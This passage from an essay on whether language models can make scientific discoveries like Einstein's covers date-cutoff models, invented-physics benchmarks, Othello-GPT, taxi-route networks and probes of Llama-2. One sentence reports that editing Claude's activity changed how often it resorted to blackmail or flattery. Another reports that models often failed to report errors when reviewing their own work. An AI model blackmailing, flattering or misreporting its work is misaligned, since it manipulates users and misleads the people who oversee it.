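where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* is the sun's mass, *c* is the speed of light, *a* is half the length of the orbit and *e* measures its elongation. For Mercury this comes to 43 arcseconds per century, the amount that was missing, and the formula has no adjustable number. But someone who kept Newton's theory could simply write down "43" as an extra constant, at a cost of perhaps ten bits. The effect on the other planets was too small to matter much. General relativity would therefore have saved about ten bits on the orbital record, far fewer than it takes to state the theory.

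But a description also includes the theories themselves, and a theory that predicts almost perfectly can still be longer than necessary. In Newton's physics, every body has one mass that determines how strongly gravity pulls it and another that determines how hard it is to accelerate. Nothing in the theory requires the two to be equal, so recording that they agree to one part in a billion takes about 30 bits for each substance tested, unless one adds a separate law that they are always equal. The equivalence principle makes that law unnecessary.

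Physicists also had two theories that contradicted each other. Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance, whereas in special relativity, Einstein's theory of 1905, no influence travels faster than light. Anyone who used both needed extra rules for when to apply each. A single theory doesn't need those rules, so it may shorten the total description even if it doesn't improve any predictions.

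Zahavy anticipates this reply and answers that simplicity is often "retrospective", since general relativity looks elegant now but the route to it did not. In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had nearly the right equations. They rejected them because they mistakenly thought the equations did not reduce to Newton's law where gravity is weak, and published ten complicated equations instead. Einstein took two more years to correct the mistake. Zahavy thinks a program driven by compression would more likely have patched Newton's theory with something like the hypothetical planet Vulcan than accepted a more complicated theory on the way to a simpler one.

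Human physicists have also patched theories that conflicted with experiments. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that supposedly carried light. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts that Hendrik Lorentz defended the ether by proposing that objects shrink as they move through it, by just enough to hide the effect of the motion.

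The answer is a valid objection to a program that accepts only changes that immediately shorten its description. It doesn't count against the claim that the best description of physics in 1915 contained general relativity. A program could also search in other ways, such as by using a list of conditions that any candidate theory had to meet, as Einstein did. His conditions included the equivalence principle and agreement with Newton for weak gravity. Einstein also had some error signal. According to Zahavy's own account, Einstein knew by the summer of 1915 that his 1913 theory gave the wrong orbit for Mercury, and this was one of his reasons for abandoning it.

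### Does "structurally incapable" follow?

Zahavy's case study shows how one person made one discovery. To justify the word "incapable", he must also show that nobody could reach the equivalence principle by another route, and that a network trained on text cannot do whatever Einstein's imagination did. His evidence for the first claim is mainly Einstein's recollections. But the physics used in the thought experiment was already in print. Physicists had known since Galileo that all bodies fall at the same rate, and anyone could work out from Newton's laws what happens in an accelerating box. One can notice that the two descriptions match by comparing sentences or equations.

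Bodily sensation is also a poor guide to the principle's most surprising consequence, that gravity bends light. When a beam of light crosses the accelerating box, the floor speeds up while the light is on its way, so the physicist inside sees the beam curve downwards. If gravity and acceleration are the same, a beam crossing a box at rest on the Earth must curve too. In a box three metres wide, it would drop by about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres, less than the width of a proton. Nobody has ever felt or seen a drop this small, and a simulator trained on videos of ordinary rooms would presumably make light travel straight. Einstein had to trust the principle over his senses to predict the bending.

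Zahavy may still be right that current language models would not have found the theory. Researchers have begun to test this empirical claim.

### Models that stop at a date

In February 2026, at an AI summit in New Delhi, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a test for artificial general intelligence. Researchers would train a model on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it discovers general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915.

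A model trained on a complete library of physics up to 1911 could pass the test without making the jump that Zahavy thinks impossible. The library would include both Einstein's 1907 article, which introduced the equivalence principle, and his 1911 paper, which used it to predict the bending of light. The model would only have to do the later work, and Zahavy accepts that a language model could do much of that. A test of the jump would need training text that stops before the 1907 article.

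*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that telling a modern model to forget what came later does not reliably remove that knowledge, especially when it is only indirectly related to the question. The alternative is to train a new model from scratch on old text.

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model with 3.3 billion weights on 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900 to see whether it would arrive at quantum mechanics and relativity. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, summarises a report in *Nature* on this and similar attempts. Hla described to the model phenomena that people could already observe at the time, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. He also gave it Einstein's thought experiment with the lift. On the photoelectric effect, the model once suggested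 that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which resembles Einstein's 1905 proposal that light comes in quanta. Mostly it failed, and produced plausible sentences in the style of old physics books.

The pulses are far from a theory. Einstein proposed that each quantum carries an energy proportional to the light's frequency, which explains why faint blue light can free electrons from some metals when bright red light cannot. Newton had described light as a stream of particles, so the idea that light comes in pieces was already in the old books. Hla's description of the lift also gave the model most of the step that Zahavy considers the hard one.

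Hla also used modern language models in the later stages of training and to judge the answers. Both uses make a success harder to interpret. Text written by a modern model can introduce modern physics into the training data, and a judge model that can produce the right answer itself may mark a vague one as correct. Hla interpreted the results cautiously.

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a larger model, with 13 billion weights, that they trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. That cutoff is too late to test whether a model could arrive at general relativity, so they suggest testing for later ideas, such as those in Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. Their early results are modest. Models trained on pre-1931 text wrote some correct one-line programs after seeing a few examples in Python, a modern programming language.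 One wrote the decoder for a simple cipher by changing a plus sign in the encoder to a minus sign.

Their main difficulty is leakage, where later text gets into the training data. When someone asked talkie who was president of the United States in 1936, it named Franklin Roosevelt and listed some of his New Deal laws. 张 reports that it sometimes answers questions about the 1950s correctly, and that the dates on historical documents are not always accurate. *Time Machine Experiments* explains that modern AI tools for turning scanned pages into text can also insert present-day facts into old documents, so talkie's makers used older software.

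A later model comes closer to Hassabis's date. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) introduces TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion weights and a cutoff of 1913, and compares it with other models. The models needed between 19 and 42 per cent more bits per byte (roughly one character) to predict text from after their cutoffs than text from before. This suggests that none of them was trained on much text from after its cutoff, but the figures are averages over all kinds of writing. A single popular book on relativity, misdated in a library catalogue, would barely change those averages but could be enough to spoil the test.

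Besides the false successes that leakage can cause, a test can produce a false failure if the model is weak. The base model of talkie scored 20.3 on the knowledge questions in *Chronologic* (2026), which tests how well language models represent the past. Two modern models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Kimi K3, scored 98.2 and 94.4. If talkie knows so much less about its own period than they do, its failure to invent the physics of the next decade is weak evidence about what a model of their ability could do with the same library. Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model that matches the original ChatGPT. Such a model would still be far behind those of 2026.

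### Invented physics

Researchers can test the strongest models by changing the physics instead of the date, because the training text cannot contain the answer if the laws are new. Zhang (2026) built three worlds for *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* and described each with 10 to 12 observations in everyday language. In one, force is proportional to velocity instead of acceleration (*F* = *mv*), so a block moves at full speed as soon as someone pulls it and stops as soon as the pull ends. Another follows Aristotle's mechanics, in which heavier things fall faster and smoke rises because its natural place is up. In the third, "Decay World", every measurable quantity loses one per cent of its value each second.

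Each model had to find rules that explained the observations, restate them so that someone else could apply them, predict what would happen in new situations and finally look for its own mistakes. It worked in a fresh session at each stage and saw only its earlier answers. It also had to avoid a list of words such as "acceleration" and "energy". A trial passed only if the model succeeded at every stage before the final review. For the first two worlds, its rules also had to form an orderly system.

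| World | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| *F* = *mv* | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Aristotle | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Decay World | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

These scores are low partly because the standard was strict. In the *F* = *mv* world, GPT-5.5 found correct rules and made correct predictions in all five trials, but failed three of them because its list of rules was repetitive or badly organised. Without the organisation requirement, the three models together would have passed nine of 15 trials. In four of its five trials, Gemini reverted to the real law, *F* = *ma*, although the observations contradicted it. The model evidently had a strong inductive bias towards the physics of its training text, which is useful in our world but harmful in one where that physics is false.

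In Decay World, the models made 60 numerical predictions. They got the direction of change right every time but its size wrong 23 times, usually by reverting to ordinary physics. Typically, the model treated energy as the quantity that decayed and calculated everything else from that. A spring's energy is proportional to the square of how far it swings, so if the energy fell by one per cent a second, a swing of 10 centimetres would still be about 6 centimetres after 100 seconds. The observed swing was 3.7 centimetres.

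Part of the fault may lie with the world, though. For small swings, the height a pendulum reaches is proportional to the square of the width of its swing. If the width shrinks by one per cent a second, the height must shrink by about two per cent a second, and both are easy to measure. The rule therefore cannot hold for every measurable quantity, and a model that looked for one underlying quantity was doing what a sensible physicist might do. The models' reviews of their own work are harder to excuse. In at least two-thirds of the trials that contained an error, the model reported no error.

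Zhang's models could not carry out experiments. In *DiscoverPhysics*, Wiemann and Smith (2026) let models choose experiments in 22 simulated worlds, with laws such as gravity that falls off at an unusual rate or forces that change over time. The strongest of eleven models passed half the worlds. This is some evidence against the claim that language models cannot form new hypotheses to explain surprising results, although many of these laws are variations on laws physicists have already written about. The strongest models consistently failed in worlds with hidden structure, such as invisible particles that act like dark matter. To solve these worlds, they would have had to propose something unseen to explain their observations, as astronomers did with Vulcan.

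Wiemann and Smith also found that good predictions did not guarantee good explanations, so a benchmark's results depend on what it scores. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) scores an AI system's forecasts of experiments the system has not seen. The paper contrasts this with NewtonBench, which mainly checks whether the system's equation is equivalent to the hidden one. NewtonBench has 324 tasks with altered laws from 12 areas of physics.

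In all these tests, the model is told that there is something to find. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) instead put twelve models in worlds with altered laws, where they could move objects and build tools, but gave them no research task and no hint that anything was unusual. This setup is closer to Einstein's position in 1907, when hardly anyone thought that gravity needed a new theory. Only one of the twelve models made any discoveries.

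### Proofs and formulas from 2026

AI systems have produced new results in mathematics and theoretical physics. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made 80 years earlier about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. 张 reports that Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the researchers behind the orbit experiments, called this real conceptual progress because the model introduced small new abstractions instead of searching by brute force. Mullainathan added that the model still combined ideas from the existing mathematical literature. Even so, the result is difficult to reconcile with a general claim that language models can only rearrange what people have already said.

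The Erdős result is much weaker evidence about forming theories from observations. Erdős had supplied the question, and mathematicians could check the answer by proof, so the task did not involve choosing which facts about the world needed explaining. The same division of labour appears in physics. In February 2026 OpenAI reported a simple formula for certain particle amplitudes, the quantities physicists use to calculate the odds of different outcomes when particles collide. Anthropic (2026) described the pattern as humans identifying the problem and models simplifying and generalising. *How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics* (Burtsev, He and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes software that checks proofs, looks for counterexamples and proposes intermediate steps. Zhang wrote that he knew of no AI system that had gone by itself from uninterpreted observations to a complete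 theory that others could check.

One AI-assisted result is closer to what Einstein did. The Nobel laureate Giorgio Parisi and his colleague Francesco Zamponi had puzzled for years over why two different descriptions of the same phenomenon gave the same answer. Spektrum's *Phasenübergang* reports that an AI model supplied the decisive idea. Finding what connects two descriptions is a large part of unifying two theories. But Parisi and Zamponi already knew that their descriptions agreed, whereas Einstein had to work out which parts of two conflicting theories to give up.

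## Game boards and maps inside trained networks

A model can arrive at correct answers about an invented world in several ways, and the answers alone often don't show which one it used. Researchers therefore also study the internal activity of trained networks. They use probes to decode features from this activity, and edit it to see whether the network's behaviour changes to match. The best-known studies used a board game, the streets of Manhattan and the map of the world.

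### Decoding and editing

A probe may succeed by computing a feature instead of finding it already computed in the network. A powerful enough probe could do this because the information needed is also in the network's input. Researchers guard against this by keeping the probe simple and by comparing its results with those of the same kind of probe fitted to a network with random weights.

A probe may also detect something that is only correlated with the feature. Gurnee and Tegmark give the example of a network whose only geographical information is a separate marker for each country. A latitude probe could learn each country's average latitude and output it whenever that country's marker was on. The results would look like a rough map, although the network had no information about where the countries are.

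Researchers test whether the network uses the decoded information by editing its activity so that the probe reads a different value. Millière and Buckner describe a case in which erasing information about singular and plural from a language model's activity made the model worse at matching verbs to subjects. A drop in performance is fairly weak evidence, since almost any large change will damage a network. The evidence is stronger if the output changes to the answer that would be right for the new value and random changes of the same size don't have this effect. Even then, the network may have other ways of reaching the same output, and the edit tests only the task used in the experiment.

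### Othello-GPT

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, applied both methods to a small transformer called Othello-GPT. They trained one version on about 112,000 championship games of Othello and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received each game as a list of squares, such as C4 or H6. Each square was one of 60 arbitrary symbols, which did not indicate that C4 is next to B4 or that there was a board. On new games, the top prediction was an illegal move 5.17 per cent of the time for the championship version, 0.01 per cent for the random-move version and 93 per cent for an untrained network.

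To check for memorisation, Li and colleagues retrained the network without any games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate on sequences of moves it had never seen was still only 0.02 per cent.

They then fitted probes to detect whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes did badly, misclassifying more than 20 per cent of squares at every layer, compared with about 27 per cent for a network with random weights. A slightly more complex, nonlinear probe misclassified only 1.7 per cent at the best layer, but failed on the random network. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board, but not in a linear form.

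A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the representation was linear and that the earlier labels had hidden this. When they labelled each disc "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move, a linear probe identified the state of 99.6 per cent of squares correctly. This is a sensible way to store the board because a move in Othello is legal if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the mover's own. That condition is the same for both colours, so the network can use the same calculations for both players.

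"Black or white" is harder for a linear probe to decode than "mine or theirs" because it depends on the product of two variables. Let *m* be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *t* be +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. A disc is black when *m* × *t* is +1. A linear probe can only add up weighted inputs, and no weighted sum of *m* and *t* can reproduce their product. The probe can still distinguish empty from occupied squares. About half the squares are empty on average over a game. A probe that gets all of those right and guesses the colour of the rest should therefore score about 75 per cent, which is almost exactly what Nanda and colleagues measured.

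The editing experiments are the more important evidence. Li and colleagues took 1,000 partly played games and changed the network's activity so that the probe read one disc as the opposite colour. If the altered board had, say, eight legal moves, they compared these with the network's top eight predictions and counted every move wrongly included or left out. The average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. They had to repeat the edit at several consecutive layers, because later layers still received unedited information and partly undid the change. Nanda and colleagues got 0.10 errors by adding a fixed vector for "mine" or "yours", and could also erase a disc from the board.

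Li and colleagues repeated the test on 1,000 altered boards that no legal game can reach, and the average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network could not have learned which moves follow those boards by seeing them in training. This result is hard to explain unless the later layers work out legal moves from the states of the squares, whatever moves led there. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the probing to seven language models, including Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that all of them learned the layout of the board when trained on Othello moves.

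### A thousand patterns of discs

Othello-GPT can't work out a position the obvious way, by keeping a board and updating it after each of up to 60 moves. It has only eight layers, and it can't feed a finished board back in when it processes the next move.

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from July 2024, suggests that the network instead computes the board with many independent rules, each covering a small area. For example, one rule applies when someone has played A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, and shifts the network's activity for B4, C4 and D4 towards "the opponent's". The rule is wrong if B4 or C4 already belongs to the mover, but other rules then outweigh it in later layers. Some neurons respond mainly to the number of moves played, which helps because some squares, such as the corners, can't be legal in the first few moves.

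The second half of the task, working out the legal moves from the board, looks similar. There are 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal, between 15 and 18 for each square. About three-quarters of them have at least one neuron that detects them almost without error. When the researchers switched off such neurons in the middle layers, the probability of the corresponding move fell by an average of 1.5 percentage points, while other moves hardly changed. Their best guess was that the whole algorithm is a collection of such rules, but they could not rule out a compact algorithm working alongside them.

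The earlier result still holds, since the rules still produce a board and edits to the board still change the moves. But the network also has other ways to reach an answer. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the network often arrives at the right moves in an earlier layer than the one where the whole board is correct.

Several readers replied to the 2024 report that the local rules may be a consequence of the hardware. A short program for checking legal moves also carries out a long series of local checks when it runs. If a machine performs all the checks at once, they look like many unrelated tests, and an observer can't see the program behind them. On this view, the network may have something close to an algorithm if its rules are all instances of one scheme. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, a write-up of a bachelor's thesis, states the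 rules for flipping discs in a single general form, as a run of one player's discs that extends in some direction until it meets one of the other player's discs.

### Taxi rides in Manhattan

Before their work on orbits, Keyon Vafa and two of his co-authors contributed to *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which became the standard evidence against hidden maps. The team took the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and generated routes between intersections. Each training sequence gave an origin, a destination and a list of directions such as "N, NW, E". The team trained some networks on the shortest routes, some on routes that were shortest after street lengths were randomly altered to imitate traffic, and some on random walks through the streets.

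All the networks scored well on the usual tests. Nearly every turn they predicted was legal, and a probe identified the current intersection in more than 90 per cent of cases. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route between new pairs of points 97 per cent of the time.

Vafa and colleagues argued that making legal moves is weak evidence of a world model, and illustrated this with a version of Connect Four. Players drop discs into seven columns and can use any column that isn't full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move more than 99 per cent of the time.

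They therefore used longer sequences in two tests. In the first, two different routes lead to the same intersection with the same destination ahead, so a network with a correct map should accept the same continuations after both. In the second, the two routes lead to different situations, so the network should accept some continuations after one route but not the other. They also tested detours by replacing some of the network's chosen turns with other legal turns and checking whether it still reached the destination by real streets.

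| Training routes | Number of routes | Same situation | Different situations | Valid routes with 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 2.9 million | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 31 million | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random walks | 91 million | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |

A perfect map would score 1 on both tests and 100 per cent on the detours. For the network trained on shortest routes, replacing one turn in a hundred reduced the share of valid routes from 99 to 69 per cent. The network trained on random walks did much better, but only 51 per cent of its routes were valid when three-quarters of its turns were replaced by the legal turn it ranked lowest.

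Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. Their program used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when a route left no alternative. The map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that could exist only as flyovers above other streets. As a check, they inserted random mistakes into correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors, and the map drawn from those was much closer to the real Manhattan. They concluded that the network was very far from recovering the street map.

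On the same two tests, the version of Othello-GPT trained on random games did well and continued to play almost perfectly after detours, while the version trained on championship games failed both. Expert games and efficient taxi routes cover only a small part of what is possible, which probably explains why the networks trained on them failed. The random data sets were also larger, but size can't be the whole explanation, since the network trained on 31 million traffic-adjusted routes did no better than the one trained on 2.9 million.

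### A good map and a lost driver

The drawn map shows where the network's routes went wrong, but not why. A driver with an accurate map will also take impossible turns if she is mistaken about where she is. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) examined the internal activity of the same random-walk network and concluded that its internal map was accurate but that it misidentified its location on that map.

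Each intersection had its own direction in the network's activity. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, the researchers could use these directions to identify the current position at least 90 per cent of the time. Given the position and a legal move, a further probe found the right next intersection in 89 per cent of cases. To test whether the network used this map, the researchers "teleported" the taxi. When a ride was one move from its destination, they edited the activity so that the taxi seemed to be at a different intersection, from which another move would reach the same destination. The network chose the new move in 93 per cent of 200 trials. It never did so without an edit, and did so 8 per cent of the time with random intersections.

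The map has to represent more than 4,500 intersections as directions in a space of about 244 dimensions, so the directions overlap. Long rides that are still far from the destination are very rare in training. On these rides, the signal for the current intersection weakens, and the signal for another can become stronger. The network then chooses a turn that is legal at that other intersection. Intersections with the same legal turns have similar directions, so many of these mistakes do no harm. Networks in the later experiments on Othello and the five-position walk also tended to confuse states with the same legal moves. Vafa and his colleagues considered that a fault, but in the taxi network it gives some protection against getting lost.

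When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct position signal throughout a ride, the proportion of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, and the score on the same-situation test rose from 0.52 to 0.69. The score was still well short of 1, so position errors may not explain every failure. In the 94 failing pairs of routes they inspected, the network's activity indicated the correct intersection after both routes, so the test was at least partly measuring how hard the rest of the ride was.

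Vafa and colleagues were right about the other two networks. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13 and 17 per cent of intersections in them. The earlier probe scored over 90 per cent, but that was an average over rides, which counts busy intersections many times. Both networks also failed almost every detour test. So a system can find the shortest route 97 per cent of the time with a poor map, and the random-walk network got lost despite having a good one.

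The training objective matters as well as the data. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes networks that learn to predict both the next token and their own next internal state. Beckmann and colleagues found 95 per cent of the street connections in one of these networks, compared with 82 per cent in a network of the same size trained on tokens alone.

### Places and dates in Llama-2

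Othello-GPT and the taxi networks were trained only on moves in worlds with exact rules. Gurnee and Tegmark probed ordinary language models, using the activity at the last token of the names of real places, people and works. The table gives the R² on held-out names for the smallest and largest Llama-2 models.

| Names | Number | 7 billion weights | 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
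| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| News headlines (publication date) | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

The scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Nonlinear probes did hardly any better. Asking the model for a place's location made little difference, but putting ten random tokens in front of the name lowered the scores.

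Gurnee and Tegmark tested whether the probe was only using a list of countries by leaving out one country at a time when training it. They measured error as the proportion of other places whose predicted locations were closer to a place's true location than its own predicted location was. For the largest model, leaving out the country raised this error from 7 to 16 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They called this weak evidence that the model has more than country markers, because it might also have markers for larger regions.

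They then searched for single neurons whose weights resembled the probe's direction, and found some whose activity tracked location or date across different kinds of names. They considered this very strong evidence that the model uses these features. But their causal tests were fairly small. In the clearest one, they gave the smallest model the name of a song, film or book followed by "was written in 19", and fixed the activity of one "time neuron" at various values. The model's predicted decade changed with the value.

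For space, they only switched neurons off. Switching off one neuron made the model worse at predicting the standard codes for tropical climates, and switching off another made it worse at predicting the word "Europe" after phrases such as "one of the oldest cities in". The same effects would occur if the neurons represented "tropical" and "European" rather than latitude and longitude. Chen and colleagues later ran a stronger test, in which they changed the represented locations of the cities themselves.

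### What word counts already contain

Marcus had doubted that language models find locations any better than older methods that only count words. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) measured the difference on the places and historical figures that Gurnee and Tegmark had used. He used static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. He averaged the vectors for names of several words, then fitted the same kind of probe.

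Static vectors predicted latitude and longitude with an R² between 0.50 and 0.59, compared with about 0.87 for the smallest Llama-2 model. The language model is clearly better, which Marcus had doubted, but word counts alone still explain at least half of the variance. The clues are often indirect. Names of places further east had vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and names further west were closer to American universities.

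Part of the gap arises because an average of the words in a name can't distinguish between places that share the name. Barenholtz also tried vectors with one entry per Wikipedia article, which removes that ambiguity. These reached 0.79 for coordinates, about the same as Pythia-2.8B, a smaller language model, and 0.80 for year of death, about the same as Llama-2. But this test supplied the correct article, whereas a language model has to infer what the name refers to. Llama-2 was still much more precise about places, with a typical error of 760 kilometres, compared with 2,450 for the article vectors.

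Giving every place the average coordinates of its country, without using any word vectors, produces an R² of 0.96, higher than any Llama-2 model achieved. A score of 0.9 is therefore not evidence of anything finer than a list of countries with their positions. When Barenholtz held out whole continents instead of countries, every method he tested, including Llama-2, did worse than giving every place the same average position.

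One of his results favours the language model. He removed everything in Llama-2's activity that could be predicted from a place's country, then fitted a new probe to the rest. Within each country, the probe's estimates correlated with the true latitudes and longitudes at about 0.54. After he also removed everything that could be predicted from the static vectors, the correlations were still 0.46 for latitude and 0.39 for longitude. So Llama-2 contains some information about where places lie within a country, and simple word counts don't account for most of it.

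Barenholtz suggests testing cases in which the facts conflict with the words. For example, a passage could describe a town called New Dallas on the coast of Norway. A system that relied only on associations with the name should place the town too close to Texas.

### Why months form a circle

Probes and plots of language models' activity often show surprisingly neat shapes. The months lie on a circle and the years lie along a curve. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derived these shapes from word counts. They started from a table with an entry for each pair of words *i* and *j*,

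*M*ᵢⱼ ≈ log( *P*ᵢⱼ / (*P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ) ),

where *P*ᵢ is how often word *i* occurs and *P*ᵢⱼ is how often the two words occur close together. The entry is positive if the words appear together more often than chance would predict. Standard methods for making word vectors in effect find the strongest patterns in this table, its leading eigenvectors, and use them as coordinates.

For months, the entry depends mostly on how far apart the two months are. January and March have about the same entry as June and August. In any table with this symmetry, the patterns are sine and cosine waves, and for months the slowest waves are the strongest. The first two coordinates of month number *j* are therefore

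*a* cos(2π*j*/12) and *a* sin(2π*j*/12),

which are points on a circle. Years do not wrap round, so their slowest wave rises over most of the range, and a linear probe can read an approximate date from it. Faster waves add precision. The same reasoning applies to places if two places appear together more often the closer they are. Karkada and colleagues confirmed the predicted shapes in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in large language models. Other work from 2026 extends the approach to hierarchies of concepts and to musical chords, where it yields the circle of fifths.

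Karkada and colleagues also deleted every sentence that contained two months, and the circle remained because many other words, presumably including "snow" and "harvest", also vary with the time of year. They explain this with a hidden variable, the season, that influences the whole vocabulary. The map does follow from correlations, which might seem to prove the sceptics right, but the word counts have a yearly pattern because people live through a yearly cycle and write about it.

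Gurnee and Tegmark presented "superficial statistics" and representations of the real world as alternatives. For maps and calendars, the statistics reflect the structure of the real world, so a network can acquire that structure by learning them. A successful probe shows that the network has acquired this structure, as the compression argument predicts. It does not show that the network has learned anything beyond word counts or can reason with the structure.

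The comparison also matters for newer claims. Barenholtz discusses a 2026 study by Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues, who decoded the emotions of characters in stories from the activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5. On similar stories that didn't name the emotion, static word vectors identified the right one of twelve emotions 41 to 51 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for uniform guessing. But Sofroniew and colleagues also found that editing the activity changed how often the model resorted to blackmail or flattery. Static vectors can't account for that result because they have no behaviour to change. Beckmann and colleagues cite another 2026 study, by Michael Lepori and colleagues, which found that language models can form a representation from their prompt and then fail to use it.

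### Can a patchwork be a model?

Othello-GPT relies on local rules that are sometimes wrong, and much of Llama-2's map consists of information about which country a place is in. Human knowledge has similar faults. Many people infer that Reno, Nevada, is east of San Diego, California, because Nevada is east of California, but Reno is further west. A probe could similarly infer a place's position from its country. Yet we would still say that these people have a model of American geography, and hardly anyone would have a model of any subject if models had to be free of such faults.

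Whether the patches work together matters more. Othello-GPT's rules all contribute to one representation of the 64 squares, which later layers use to find legal moves, so an edit to one disc changes the prediction for every move that depends on it. Block's conversation machine stores each reply as a separate entry, so an edit to one leaves the others unchanged. By this standard, Othello-GPT has a model of the board and the taxi network trained on random walks has a model of Manhattan, while the taxi networks trained on shortest routes have at best fragments of one.

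Such a model can still be hard to use for anything new. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Mitchell points out that a map is useful only to someone who can read it, and asks what reads the map when it is inside a brain or a machine. In Othello-GPT, the later layers read the map of the board, but only to find legal moves. A person who understands how discs trap each other can immediately play on a larger board, or play a variant in which only diagonal lines count. A network with separate detectors for each square would presumably have to relearn most of the rules. One could test how separate its rules are by removing from the training data every game in which discs turn over along one edge of the board, then checking whether the network predicts the right moves in such games.

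## What makes an internal structure represent the world

Parts of Othello-GPT's activity match the squares of a board, and parts of Llama-2's roughly match the globe. Few philosophers now think that such a match is enough for the networks to represent the board or the globe. In a match of this kind, relations among internal states correspond to relations among things in a domain, much as distances on a paper map match distances on the ground. Philosophers were arguing about whether this makes the states represent the domain long before anyone applied the idea to neural networks.

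### Newman's objection to Russell

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that we know the structure of the physical world and nothing else about it. For example, when we hear notes of different pitches, we can infer that their causes also form a series, but not what property orders them. The mathematician Max Newman replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) that such knowledge would be almost worthless.

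Newman defines two systems as having the same structure if we can pair off their members so that two members of the first are related exactly when their partners in the second are. For example, suppose we draw a dot for each person in a group and join two dots with a line if those people know each other. The drawing has the same structure as the group, although its dots and lines don't resemble people or the relation of knowing someone.

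Suppose the group consists of four people who know each other in a ring, so that each knows two of the others. Take any four objects, such as a spoon, the Moon, a comma and Portugal. Russell, like logicians today, treats a relation as just the set of pairs it holds between. The list spoon–Moon, Moon–comma, comma–Portugal and Portugal–spoon is therefore a relation that puts the four objects in a ring. So someone who knows only that *some* relation arranges certain things in a ring of four knows only that there are four of them. The same is true of any structure, however complicated, if there are enough objects.

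As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* explains, William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman pointed out in 1985 that saying only that a theory's hidden structure exists adds almost nothing to saying that its predictions are right. They considered replacing a theory's claims about unobservable things with the claim that there are some things, related in some way, that fit the theory. If the original theory is consistent and all its observable predictions are correct, the new version must be true, provided the world contains enough objects. A definition of "semantic model" that required only a matching structure would have the same defect, and even Block's conversation machine would satisfy it.

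Research with probes can run into the same trouble. In the smallest Llama-2 model, each vector contains 4,096 numbers. Suppose someone assigns the names of 4,000 places on Earth to random positions on Mars. A linear probe has enough adjustable numbers to reproduce all 4,000 positions, so Llama-2 would seem to contain a map of Mars. But the probe would fail on any name left out of the fitting. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes succeeded on such names, which rules out an accident of this kind. Newman accepted that facts about structure are important when they concern a definite relation, and a probe that works on new cases identifies such a relation.

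Even a structural match that is no accident does not determine what represents what. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, notes that similarity runs in both directions but representation does not, since a map represents a city without the city representing the map. One structure can also match several domains. The five-state pattern that predicts the walk between two walls fits a lift in a five-storey building equally well. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, argues that on one reading of Russell, structural knowledge is far from trivial because it is knowledge of how objects are related. But it still doesn't identify those objects.

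### Swapping Oslo and Rome

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) that the same gap exists for a whole language. Settling which sentences are true does not settle what any of the words refer to. One example is a language with three names and two predicates, used in a world that contains only three cities.

| Expression | Usual reference | Swapped reference |
|---|---|---|
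| "Oslo" | Oslo | Rome |
| "Rome" | Rome | Oslo |
| "Cairo" | Cairo | Cairo |
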